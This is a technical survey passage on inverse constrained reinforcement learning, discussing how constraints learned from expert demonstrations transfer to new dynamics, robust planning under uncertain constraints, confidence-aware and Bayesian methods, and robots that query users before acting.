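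The constant factor doesn't matter under a hard constraint, because a penalty of 0.1 on the short action becomes a ban that holds for any goal reward. But a neural network rarely outputs exactly zero for a safe action, so the learner needs a cutoff below which it ignores the penalty. It also has to remove penalties on actions with no reward advantage, such as the slow four-step route, or it will ban them too.

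Under a soft constraint, the learner must also rescale the budget. If the learned penalty is twice the true cost, for example, the budget must double. The learner can't determine this factor from the penalty alone, but if the expert used the whole budget in the source, the expert's expected total penalty equals the rescaled budget. The learner can then measure that total and use it as the limit in the target.

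## What happens to learned constraints when the dynamics change

In the two-route example, a second action leads to cell $x$ only in the target environment. A cost learned on the short action doesn't stop the agent from entering $x$ by this second action, but a cost on the cell itself would.

Costs on states therefore seem safer to transfer, but they can still reflect the original dynamics, which affect the states an expert avoids. Suppose cell $x$ itself is harmless, but its floor is so icy that the expert would slide into a pit in the next cell. The expert avoids both cells, and a learner that copies this will forbid both. An agent with spiked shoes could cross $x$ safely, but the learned constraint would stop it.

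### The backward reachable tube

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens generally. It distinguishes the failure set from the backward reachable tube, which also contains the states from which the agent can no longer prevent failure. In the icy example, the failure set is the pit, and the tube is the pit and cell $x$.

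By their lemma, avoiding the failure set and avoiding the tube lead to the same optimal policies. An agent in the tube is bound to fail, so a policy that never fails never enters it. The tube also includes the failure set, so a policy that avoids the tube never fails. We therefore can't tell from safe demonstrations on one system which of the two the expert meant to avoid.

The tube is calculated for the worst possible disturbance, such as the strongest possible wind. If the wind is usually milder, an expert could enter the tube and leave it safely, so the two constraints would no longer be equivalent.

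Qadri and colleagues also prove that an idealized learning procedure recovers exactly the tube. The procedure begins with no constraint and trains an agent to maximize reward while keeping its behavior partly random, so that it has some chance of visiting every state. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's states from the expert's. If $\rho(s)$ is how often each of them visits state $s$, the best classifier is

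$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho^{\text{agent}}(s)}{\rho^{E}(s)} .$$

This value is infinite in every state the expert never visits. If the expert also acts partly at random, and so visits every state outside the tube, the value is infinite in exactly the states inside the tube.

The theorem depends heavily on that coverage, because the set it recovers is every state the expert did not visit. This is the trivial constraint that multi-task learning is meant to avoid, and it is correct only if the expert has visited every safe state. One expert rarely does, so Qadri and colleagues suggest combining demonstrations of many tasks.

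In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, one of the robots Yang and Sibai (2025) simulated could stop instantly, so its tube was the same as its failure set, a circular obstacle. They trained on 150 trajectories concentrated around the obstacle. The learned constraint correctly marked the obstacle as unsafe, but because coverage was incomplete, it also marked safe areas farther away that the expert had not visited.

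Learned constraints were then used to label states for training a safety filter, which corrects a controller's unsafe actions. For a simulated car with unchanged dynamics, 1.8% of runs with this filter ended in a collision, compared with 0.3% for a filter trained on true labels. For a quadrotor, the rates were 17.1% and 1.5%. A learned tube can thus be useful in the system it came from, but its errors may matter much more in some systems than in others.

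### A car with more or less control

Qadri and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car had a basic speed of 0.6, and a disturbance could push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. The limits on how much the controls could change the speed and how fast they could turn the car were both 1.5 in the agile version and 0.7 in the less agile version.

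These limits explain why the tubes differ. If a car faces the obstacle and the disturbance pushes it straight ahead at 0.6, the agile car can reverse at 0.9 and get away. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so it keeps moving toward the obstacle until it has turned, and it turns less than half as fast. Its tube therefore extends farther from the obstacle.

For each car, the researchers collected demonstrations of about 200 tasks with different starts and goals, from experts who knew where the obstacle was. They learned a constraint from each car's demonstrations with a multi-task method and computed the true tubes separately on a grid of eight million states. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the one for the less agile car was larger. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to limited coverage. More tasks would have required much more computation, because the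 method trains a policy for each one.

They also report classification scores averaged over three random seeds, but they describe these scores as comparing the learned set with the failure set, not the tube, so the main evidence for the match is visual. The boundary also depends on a cutoff. The researchers marked a state as unsafe if the network's output, which ranged from $-1$ to 1, was above 0.6. Yang and Sibai found that their filter's performance was highly sensitive to its cutoff, and they used values between 0.3 and 0.6 for different systems.

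### Moving between more and less agile systems

A braking car shows what a learned tube does in a new system. A car traveling at speed $v$ that can brake at a rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop, so it is in the tube if it is closer to a wall than that. Suppose a learner has recovered the exact tube of a car that brakes at 5 m/s² and uses it to plan for cars that brake at other rates, all traveling at 10 m/s.

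| Target's braking | Distance it needs to stop | Distance the plan must allow | Learned constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s² | 20 m | 20 m | Exact |
| 5 m/s² | 10 m | 10 m | Exact |
| 10 m/s² | 5 m | 10 m | Too strict |

The first row may be surprising, because the learned constraint permits a car to be 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s. But a car with weak brakes can't avoid breaking the constraint later if it starts from there. After braking for 10 m, it would be moving at about 7 m/s with 5 m left. That is the limit of the learned tube, and the car would then cross it. A planner that looks ahead avoids this by starting to brake at 20 m. An agent that only checks its current state against the constraint would brake too late.

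The lemma's argument also works for any learned set $\hat{\mathcal C}$ that lies between the failure set $\mathcal F$ and the target's own tube:

$$\mathcal F\subseteq\hat{\mathcal C}\subseteq\text{tube of the target}.$$

If the target system can do only what the source could, and the two are otherwise the same, the source's tube lies inside the target's. The learned constraint is then exact, meaning that the policies that satisfy it are exactly those that avoid failure in the target.

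Qadri and colleagues reach this conclusion for a source so agile that its tube is just the failure set. They write that the plan would be too cautious when the source is moderately agile and the target is less agile. This contradicts their own ordering of the tubes, in which the source's tube lies inside the target's, as in the first row of the table.

When the target is more agile than the source, the learned set includes states from which the target could escape. The target may then have to take a longer route, and sometimes, as Qadri and colleagues note, the planning problem is infeasible because no policy can satisfy the constraint. For example, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² and starts 7 m from the wall at 10 m/s could stop in 5 m, but its initial state already violates the learned constraint.

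A plan that satisfies the constraint is still safe in all these cases if the learned set contains the whole failure set. For that, the unconstrained agent must have been able to reach every dangerous state in the source environment. If a wall kept both the agent and the expert out of a dangerous room, the classifier has no data about the room, and the agent may enter it in a target environment that has no wall.

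### Combining constraints from several dynamics

Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set by learning one constraint for each of several systems and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. Each constraint's forbidden set contains the failure set, so their intersection does too. The intersection equals the failure set if, for each state outside the failure set, at least one of the systems can avoid failure when starting there.

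In the braking example, the intersection is the tube of the car with the best brakes, so demonstrations from the other cars add nothing. The method is more useful when the systems have different strengths, such as one car that brakes hard and another that turns sharply. The intersection then excludes any state from which at least one of the cars can escape.

The intersection also corrects some gaps in coverage, because it permits any state that at least one expert visited, even if the others never did. But if any one of the learned constraints omits a real danger, the intersection omits it too. The researchers did not test this proposal and left it for future work.

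They also suggest learning constraints on features that don't depend on the dynamics and that the target system can match. CoCoRL's guarantee held under new dynamics for a similar reason, since it only requires the target's expected features to stay within the demonstrated range.

Demonstrations under a second set of dynamics, like demonstrations of a second task, can help show whether the danger is in an action or a cell. If the new dynamics add a second action into $x$ and the expert uses it, the cell is safe. If the expert still takes the long route, gas in the cell would explain both choices, but the second entrance might also have a rotten plank.

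### A bound based on the angle between transition laws

In *Understanding Constraint Inference*, Yue and colleagues study whether a learned cost leads to nearly optimal behavior under new dynamics. They assume that the agent maximizes $r-\lambda c$ plus an $\alpha$-weighted bonus for randomness. They call a learned cost $\varepsilon$-transferable if the policy that is truly optimal under the new dynamics scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible policy when both are scored with the learned cost.

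The bound depends on cost additions of the form $(E-\gamma P)V$, which leave the best policy unchanged, as in the formula for feasible costs. In the two-route example, a cost of 1 on the gas and a cost of 0.9 on the rotten plank differ by exactly such an addition. They no longer differ this way under the target's dynamics, because moving the cost of the gas to the step into $x$ would also require a cost on the second entrance.

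For each transition law, these harmless additions form a subspace with one dimension for each state. Principal angles measure how differently two such subspaces are oriented. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. It is always zero, because adding the same constant to every cost is harmless under any dynamics. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The last angle is the largest, $\theta_{\max}$.

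For example, an environment might have two states and two actions, one that stays in the current state and one that switches to the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, making the switch fail 10% of the time gives a largest angle of about 0.3 degrees, while swapping the effects of the two actions gives 84 degrees.

The proof by Yue and colleagues leads to the bound

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{1}{2\eta}\Big(\lambda' d\,\sin\theta_{\max}+\sqrt{2\varepsilon_1/\sigma}\Big)^2 .$$

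Here $d$ is the distance between the learned and true costs, ignoring additions that are harmless in the target, and $\lambda'$ is the weight on cost in the target. $\varepsilon_1$ is the learned cost's gap under the target's reward and the source's dynamics, and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants. The published theorem omits $\lambda'$ and has a simpler form with a factor of one half that the proof doesn't support. If the dynamics stay the same, the angle is zero and only the term with $\varepsilon_1$ remains.

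The theorem also requires every policy to visit every feasible state with some minimum frequency $\mu_{\min}$, where a state is feasible if at least one action in it has zero cost. The two-route example doesn't meet this assumption because, if the danger is the plank, $x$ is feasible but an agent that takes the long route never visits it. Starting each episode in a random state would satisfy the assumption.

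Even then, the constants make the bound very loose. $\eta$ is $\alpha\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^2$, and $\sigma$ shrinks exponentially as the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows. On a seven-by-seven grid with eight actions and a discount factor of 0.7, $\mu_{\min}$ is at most 1/49. If it takes that value, $\alpha$ and the largest corrected reward are both 1, and corrected rewards differ by at most 2 in total distance, the bound is about 180 trillion times $\varepsilon_1$ even with unchanged dynamics.

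A learner also can't calculate the bound from demonstrations alone, because $d$, $\lambda'$ and $\varepsilon_1$ all depend on the true cost. If the true cost is in the feasible set, the largest distance between any two of its members could replace $d$, but the other two quantities would still be unknown.

The theorem also has a problem with hard constraints, the case for which Yue and colleagues present it. When the weight $\lambda'$ on cost is finite, the bonus for randomness gives every action some probability, including forbidden ones, so meeting a budget of exactly zero would require an infinite $\lambda'$. The bound is then infinite unless the learned cost is perfect or the angle is zero. The theorem is therefore more useful for understanding which changes in dynamics matter than for certifying a particular transfer.

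### Identifying rewards when the constraints are known

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the reverse of the ICRL problem. The learner knows the constraints and has to infer the reward. The results are about rewards, not costs, but they show how a constraint can limit what the learner can infer from an expert's behavior.

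In one of their examples, an expert repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. The expert also values randomness, so without a constraint it would choose the better action 88% of the time. A constraint limits that action to 75%, so the expert chooses it 75% of the time, and would do the same if its reward were 5. The learner can therefore conclude only that the better action is worth at least about 1.1 more than the other. If the learner ignored the constraint, it would infer a difference of about 1.1, and its agent would still choose the better action only 75% of the time after the constraint was lifted.

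Without such a constraint, the learner can recover the reward from this kind of expert, up to the harmless additions described above. When the expert is at the limit of a constraint, the learner can also add any positive multiple of that constraint's cost to the reward without changing the expert's behavior.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward is certain to transfer to all similar transition laws and all budgets only if the learner knows it up to a constant. With no restrictions on the reward, demonstrations in one environment with more than one state never provide this. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features $\Phi$, they can identify it exactly when

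$$\operatorname{rank}[\Phi,\;E-\gamma P,\;\Psi]=\operatorname{rank}\Phi+\operatorname{rank}[E-\gamma P,\;\Psi],$$

where $\Psi$ contains the costs of the constraints. This means that no reward built from the features can be mistaken for a harmless addition or a constraint's cost. A learner that knows the transition law can check the condition before seeing a demonstration.

A hard constraint doesn't need to be identified so precisely, because the learner only has to know which state-action pairs are forbidden. But observing experts under different dynamics helps with learning rewards too. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, considers two experts with the same reward but different dynamics. It finds that the learned reward transfers better when the second principal angle between the two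 experts' transition laws is larger. A large angle between a source and the target, however, hurts transfer.

Villin and colleagues propose a method for choosing where to request demonstrations. They prove that its worst error across a fixed set of possible dynamics falls roughly as $1/n$ over $n$ rounds, at a rate that doesn't depend on the size of the set. The guarantee applies to experts who have no constraints and whose rewards are weighted sums of known features. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

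### Adding a margin for the mismatch

A learner that knows how the source and target differ can tighten a constraint to allow for the difference. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues, 2026) does this with control barrier functions. Such a function $b$ is zero or positive in a set of safe states, and in each of these states at least one action keeps $b$ from falling faster than a limit. The limit shrinks to zero as $b$ does, so an agent that always takes such actions never leaves the set.

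The method starts with a barrier function $b_1$ for a simple model and creates one for a more complex target. For each target state $x_2$, it finds the closest state of the simple model, $\Pi(x_2)$, and the remaining difference $V$ between the two. The new barrier function is

$$b_2(x_2)=b_1(\Pi(x_2))-\varphi(V),$$

where $\varphi$ is the safety margin. The margin has to satisfy

$$\varphi'(V)\,\alpha_V(V)\ge\alpha_b(\varphi(V))+r(V).$$

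Here $\alpha_V$ describes how quickly the two systems can be brought back together, $\alpha_b$ is the permitted rate of decrease for $b_1$, and $r$ bounds the effect of the mismatch in dynamics. If $\alpha_V = 3V$, $\alpha_b = \varphi$ and $r = 0.5V$, a margin of $0.25V$ is enough, and doubling $r$ doubles this margin.

Unlike the angle-based bound, this margin doesn't depend on an unknown true cost. It requires a valid barrier function for the simple model, a way to measure how far apart the two systems are, and a limit on their mismatch. Bousias and colleagues acknowledge that the functions linking the systems can be hard to derive and suggest learning them from data.

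One test of the method used a simulated quadrotor flying among spherical obstacles. The simple model was a point that could accelerate in any direction. The original flight path would have caused collisions, but the filtered one kept clear of every obstacle. But the test doesn't show how well the margin works, because the closest state of the simple model always had the same position and velocity as the quadrotor, which made both $V$ and the margin zero.

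The proof also has a gap that matters for less agile targets. It assumes that every action satisfies the barrier condition, whereas the definition requires only that one does. In the braking example, all the cars have the same states and obey the same equations, so the mismatch and the margin are both zero. The transferred barrier function would allow the car with weak brakes to be 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s, although that car needs 20 m to stop. The guarantee also requires that the target can carry out a safe action. The designer could ensure this in the example by replacing the stopping distance $v^2/10$ in the barrier function with $v^2/5$, but would first have to know how weak the target's brakes are.

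## Why caution about constraints fails differently from caution about rewards

A robust plan has to satisfy the constraint under every feasible cost function, and sometimes no policy can. A learner that is unsure about the reward rather than the constraint doesn't have this problem, because it can choose the policy with the highest worst-case return over all feasible reward functions. If rewards are bounded, such a policy always exists, although it may perform poorly.

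### Two worst-case problems

Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of feasible rewards and $\mathcal C$ the feasible cost set. With an unknown reward, the cautious learner solves

$$\max_\rho\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

When the reward is known but the constraint is unknown, it looks for the robust plan described earlier, which earns as much reward as possible while staying within budget for every $c\in\mathcal C$.

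The reward problem ranks all policies by their worst case. The constraint problem first removes policies and then ranks whatever is left.

Suppose an agent has two routes, worth 10 and 4 under one reward hypothesis and 2 and 5 under another. If the agent must commit to one route, the second is the cautious choice, because it guarantees 4 and the first guarantees only 2. An agent that can choose at random can guarantee more. If it takes the first route with probability $p$, it expects $4+6p$ under one hypothesis and $5-3p$ under the other. Both equal about 4.67 at $p=1/9$.

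Now suppose the reward is known, but there are two hypotheses about a hard constraint. One forbids the first route and the other forbids the second. No policy satisfies both. Choosing a route at random doesn't help, because any chance of a forbidden visit exceeds a budget of zero.

| Hypothesis | First route | Second route | First route one time in nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 10 | 4 | 4.67 |
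| Reward 2 | 2 | 5 | 4.67 |
| Constraint 1 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Constraint 2 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A single expert's behavior can support two such constraint hypotheses. For example, the short road in a source environment might cross a bridge and then go through a tunnel. The expert takes a longer road that avoids both, so the danger could be on the bridge or in the tunnel. In the target environment, the long road is closed and two new roads are open, one crossing only the bridge and the other going only through the tunnel. If just one of the two is dangerous, one of the new roads is safe, but a robust plan can use neither because each is unsafe under one of the hypotheses.

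This can't happen in the source, because the expert's policy stays within budget under every feasible cost. That policy remains a fallback if only the reward changes, but not if the long road is closed.

### The expert as a fallback when the reward is unknown

Older work on imitation also relies on the expert as a fallback. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat imitation as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the reward, which is a weighted sum of known features. The value of the game is

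$$v^*=\max_\psi\;\min_w\;\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big],$$

where $\psi$ is a random choice among deterministic policies, $\mu(\psi)$ contains its expected discounted features, $\mu_E$ contains the expert's, and the weights $w$ are non-negative and add up to one.

Syed and Schapire prove that $v^*$ is never negative, because the best policy for any fixed reward does at least as well as the expert, and von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the value is the same whichever player moves first. If some policy collects more of every feature than the expert, $v^*$ is positive and the learner beats the expert whatever the weights are. Their algorithm finds the learner's policy by repeatedly solving an ordinary planning problem and then shifting weight to the features on which the learner did worst relative to the expert. The number of rounds it needs grows only logarithmically with the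 number of features.

The proof assumes that the learner acts in the expert's environment. If the dynamics change and no policy can match the expert's features, $v^*$ can be negative. The game still has a solution, which is the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall. The constraint problem has no such compromise unless the designer adds one.

*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) drops the comparison with the expert and maximizes the lowest total the learner could get under any feasible reward. A reward is feasible if the expert's total comes within a chosen tolerance of the best possible total. In the paper's example, the expert's route is worth 100 under one reward and 70 under another, and a different route is worth 90 under both. With a tolerance of 25, both rewards are feasible, so the cautious learner takes the other route and guarantees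 90 instead of 70. Under Syed and Schapire's criterion, it would keep to the expert's route, because the other route could be worth 10 less.

### Adding a hypothesis

A new constraint hypothesis adds an inequality, so it can only shrink the set of permitted policies. If the true constraint is already among the hypotheses, every robust plan is within the true budget before and after the addition. Under a soft constraint, the new plan may have a higher true cost than the old one, but it can't exceed the budget. The learner also knows the reward, so it can calculate exactly how much reward it loses through the extra caution.

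Adding caution about constraints can make a learner less safe if the true constraint is missing from the set of hypotheses it considers. Suppose the second of two routes is forbidden, but the learner considers only the hypothesis that nothing is forbidden. It takes the first route because it earns more. If someone adds the false hypothesis that the first route is forbidden, the learner switches to the second and breaks the constraint.

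Adding a reward hypothesis can never raise the guaranteed reward, but it can raise or lower the reward the agent actually receives, even if the set already contained the truth. Suppose an agent must commit to one of two routes and picks the one with the better worst case. Under the hypotheses (10, 4) and (2, 5), where each pair gives the rewards of the first and second routes, it takes the second. Adding (6, 0) reduces that route's worst case from 4 to 0, so the agent switches to the first, whose worst case is 2. Its actual reward rises from 4 to 10 if the truth is (10, 4), but falls from 5 to 2 if the truth is (2, 5).

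A large enough gain can also make up for a risk when the rewards are uncertain, but not when the constraints are. If the first route were worth 8 instead of 2 under the second reward hypothesis, the cautious agent would take it. Under a hard constraint, a forbidden route remains forbidden however much it earns. Learned penalties lacked this protection when Yue and colleagues raised the rewards in the target. But the cautious agent must then avoid any route that even one constraint hypothesis forbids, however far-fetched the hypothesis is and however much reward is at stake.

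### Hypotheses that make caution useless

A reward of zero everywhere is feasible for any expert. If rewards can't be negative, including it makes every policy's worst-case return zero, so the learner has no reason to prefer one policy to another. Excluding the zero reward isn't enough, because multiplying a feasible reward by 0.001 gives another feasible reward that is nearly as uninformative. The learner has to fix the scale, as Syed and Schapire do by making the reward weights sum to one. Comparing policies with the expert also helps. Every policy ties with the expert under a zero reward, so the learner can't guarantee an improvement, but it can still reject policies that might do worse.

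Lazzati and colleagues show that when rewards must be linear in known features, zero can be the only feasible reward. For example, if an expert can choose a feature value of 0, 0.5 or 1 and chooses 0.5, a positive weight would make 1 better and a negative weight would make 0 better, so only a weight of zero makes the expert's choice optimal.

A zero cost is harmless by comparison, because it adds the inequality $0\le\epsilon$, which every policy satisfies. The problems come from the strictest constraint hypotheses, such as the trivial one that forbids everything the expert didn't do.

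An empty feasible cost set is more dangerous than an empty set of permitted policies. An expert's occasional mistakes can leave the cost set empty, and the robust program then has no cost inequalities and permits every policy. A learner must therefore check that the set is not empty before planning. If no policy is permitted, the solver reports that the problem is infeasible, which shows that the learner has no safe plan.

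### Too few hypotheses or too many

Removing constraint hypotheses makes an empty plan less likely, but it may remove the true one. In the road example, the minimal feasible cost set of Yue and colleagues gives a positive cost only to the turn onto the short road, because only that action has a positive reward advantage. In the target environment, this set would permit both new roads. The agent would take whichever gave more reward, although at least one of them leads into danger.

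Without minimality, the set includes constraints that forbid each new road, because the expert used neither, so the learner is safe but has no plan. The hull that Lindner and colleagues build from demonstrations has a similar limit, because enlarging it would remove the safety guarantee. A better algorithm therefore can't remove the dilemma with the same demonstrations and assumptions. The learner needs more information, such as demonstrations of several tasks, which *DIAL* (2025) uses to find feasible solutions for new tasks.

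Caution about rewards also favors what the expert has shown, but less rigidly. In a test by Huang and colleagues, an expert crossed a 10-by-10 grid with four types of terrain, and the learner then had to cross a 50-by-50 grid that also contained a fifth. The learner's policy avoided the unfamiliar terrain completely and otherwise preferred the same terrain as the expert. It kept even farther from the unfamiliar terrain when moves were partly random. The comparison policy, which gave the fifth terrain a random reward, crossed it.

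A second test required an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart with an unknown object on each side, one blue and one yellow. One expert had moved away from the blue object when only that object was present. A learner that had seen only this expert avoided both objects. When the researchers added an expert who had moved toward the yellow object, the learner also moved farther in that direction.

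If every path to the goal had crossed unfamiliar terrain, the learner in the grid could still have chosen the path that crossed the least of it. A learner that avoided all unfamiliar terrain because it might be forbidden would have had no way to reach the goal.

### A safe default or the smallest violation

A designer can ensure that a robust plan always exists by providing an action known to be safe, such as stopping. The action must be safe in the target and available from every state where the learner might need it. A delivery robot can usually stop, but a plane can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops on a highway may cause an accident. The learner must also discard any hypothesis that assigns a cost to this default action, so the designer needs separate evidence that the action is safe, as with CoCoRL's default controller.

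A safe default may also achieve nothing. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider a robot that has to switch something off without disturbing objects that its user cares about. The robot could avoid disturbing anything by staying where it is, so they require it to reach its goal with some minimum frequency. With this requirement, there may again be no policy that qualifies.

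Another option is to accept a violation but make the worst one as small as possible:

$$\min_\rho\;\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\;\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

With bounded costs, this problem always has a solution. It is the reward problem with $-c$ in place of $r$, so Syed and Schapire's game can be adapted to solve it. Their paper includes a version of the game without an expert that has this form.

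The drawback is that the size of each cost now matters, even under a hard constraint. If the bridge and the tunnel each have a possible cost of 1, the agent chooses between them with equal probability and has a worst-case expected cost of 0.5. If the possible cost of the tunnel is 10, the agent takes the bridge about 91% of the time, and it breaks the constraint that often if the bridge is dangerous. The expert's behavior doesn't show how large either cost is, so these probabilities come from the designer's assumptions.

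Zhang and colleagues don't allow this kind of compromise. They note that their problem resembles a standard one in linear programming, which is to remove the fewest constraints needed for a solution to exist. But their robot may remove a constraint only after the user says the change is acceptable.

### Choosing a confidence level

A learner can also satisfy a constraint that is probably strict enough, instead of every constraint that might be true. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose how confident the learner must be that its constraint is at least as strict as the true one.

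Their method gives each trajectory a safety score between 0 and 1, which they describe as the fraction of people who would judge it safe. The exact score is unknown, so a neural network compares the trajectory with the demonstrations and outputs a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. For 90% confidence, the learner uses the 10th percentile of this distribution, which the true score should exceed with 90% probability. The learner trains the network to make the demonstrations likely under these cautious scores.

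More evidence makes the same confidence level less restrictive. If the comparisons provide the equivalent of nine observations that a trajectory is safe and none that it is unsafe, the score at 90% confidence (the 10th percentile) is 0.79. With 99 such observations, it is 0.98. At 70% confidence, nine observations give a score of 0.89.

The researchers tested the method on five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks, repeating each experiment 50 times. At a confidence level of 70%, fewer than 30% of trajectories broke the constraint for every robot except the pendulum, where all the methods performed poorly. On a simulated two-legged walker, they tried confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and higher levels led to fewer violations but less reward. In their experience, 70% to 80% gave the best balance.

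The method can also show when a learner needs more demonstrations. If the constraint at the required confidence leaves no policy with enough reward, the user can collect more demonstrations and try again. On the walker at 80% confidence, the reward rose as demonstrations increased from 100 to 200 to 300, and violations stayed below 20% at the end of training.

These violation rates are only indirect evidence that the confidence levels are accurate. An agent with too loose a constraint won't always violate the true one, so the violation rate could be below 30% even if far fewer than 70% of the learned constraints were strict enough. The percentile also applies to each trajectory separately. If the scores of ten trajectories each had an independent 10% chance of being too high, the chance that none was too high would be only 35%.

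Requiring only a certain level of confidence can leave a learner with a usable plan if one hypothesis is much more likely than the others. Suppose exactly one of two roads is dangerous, with a 90% probability that it is the bridge and a 10% probability that it is the tunnel. The learner can then be 90% confident of avoiding the danger by forbidding only the bridge. If the probabilities are equal, any confidence level above 50% requires forbidding both roads, so the learner has no plan.

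### Weighting constraints by probability

Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, provide such probabilities. Their method, BICRL, starts with a prior probability for each constraint and updates it with the demonstrations:

$$P(c\mid D)\propto P(D\mid c)\,P(c).$$

The method can learn from incomplete trajectories and from experts who make mistakes. The researchers report that it infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods and leads to safer policies. They also suggest using the probabilities to choose which demonstrations to request and to plan more cautiously. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024), a follow-up, uses demonstrations that a person has sorted into ranked groups, so the learner can distinguish serious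 violations from minor ones.

However, the demonstrations can't always determine the probabilities. In the road example, forbidding the bridge rules out the same road as forbidding the tunnel, so $P(D\mid c)$ is the same for both and the final odds equal the prior odds. If the learner ends up 90% sure that the bridge is the danger, it must have started out nine times as confident in the bridge as in the tunnel. This problem affects exactly the hypotheses that the feasible cost set can't separate.

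Under a hard constraint, the size of a cost has no meaning, so the learner should minimize the probability of a violation rather than the expected cost. Suppose the bridge has a 90% chance of carrying a cost of 1, and the tunnel has a 10% chance of carrying a cost of 10. The expected cost is then 0.9 on the bridge road and 1 on the tunnel road, so a learner that minimizes expected cost would take the bridge road, even though it is nine times as likely to break the constraint.

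### How much reward caution costs in experiments

Recent tests by Papadopoulos and Vouros, in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, show how hard it is to balance caution and reward. Their method, SafeQIL, doesn't infer a constraint. It trains a classifier to estimate how likely each state is to belong to the demonstrations. Let $\phi(s)$ be this estimate and $r$ the task reward. The agent then learns from a mixture of the reward and a penalty for unfamiliar states:

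$$R(s,a)=\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s).$$

SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the expert's action in a similar demonstrated state. The penalties apply to single steps, so an agent that has strayed from the demonstrations still benefits from returning to familiar states. A method that scores whole trajectories can penalize an entire trajectory for one unfamiliar step.

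The experiments compared SafeQIL with several other methods on four simulated tasks, each with 40 human demonstrations. The other methods included VICRL, which learns a probability distribution over constraints, and an ordinary agent that ignored safety. Each table entry gives the average reward, then the average cost.

| Task | Ordinary agent | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
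| Reach goals among hazards | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object with a car | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost in every task, by 30% to 92% compared with the ordinary agent. VICRL had a lower average cost in three of the four tasks, but it gave up much more reward in the two car tasks. Some of these differences are uncertain because each method had only three training runs. In the button task, for example, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost was 73, larger than its average.

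The human demonstrators earned positive rewards at zero cost in all four tasks, so the true constraints allowed useful policies. Both methods lost reward in the car tasks because they failed to find such policies.

SafeQIL resembles caution about rewards more than caution about constraints. It always produces a policy, but a large enough reward in familiar states can outweigh the penalty for crossing unfamiliar ones. SafeQIL limits the value of unfamiliar actions, which is intended to prevent this. In the first task, removing the limit slightly reduced the average cost, from 34.2 to 29.0, but increased its standard deviation across runs from 2.7 to 14.0, so the limit made the results more consistent but not safer on average.

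### Asking before acting

A person who knows the constraint can resolve an ambiguity that no weighting of the demonstrations can resolve. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's earlier *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018) considers a robot that already has a safe policy and asks questions to find a better one. Their 2020 paper covers the harder case where the robot starts without a safe policy. The robot asks whether it may make particular changes, such as dirtying a carpet or moving a box, until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. It aims to ask as few questions as possible on average.

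The best question isn't always about the plan that seems most likely to work. In one of the paper's examples, two paths both require changing feature 1, but one also requires changing feature 2 and the other feature 3. The chance that a change is acceptable is 50% for feature 1 and 60% for each of the others. A robot that picks the most promising path and asks about its most promising feature starts with feature 2 or 3 and needs 2.24 questions on average. Starting with feature 1 takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both paths.

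Finding the best sequence of questions becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose one question at a time, favoring those that would make the most progress toward finding a safe policy or showing that none exists. In their experiments, this came close to the best possible sequence with much less computation. The method assumes that the robot and the user describe the world with the same features, and that the user answers correctly.

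In the road example, one question about the bridge is enough if exactly one of the two places is dangerous. If both might be dangerous, the learner may also need to ask about the tunnel, and may find that neither road is safe.
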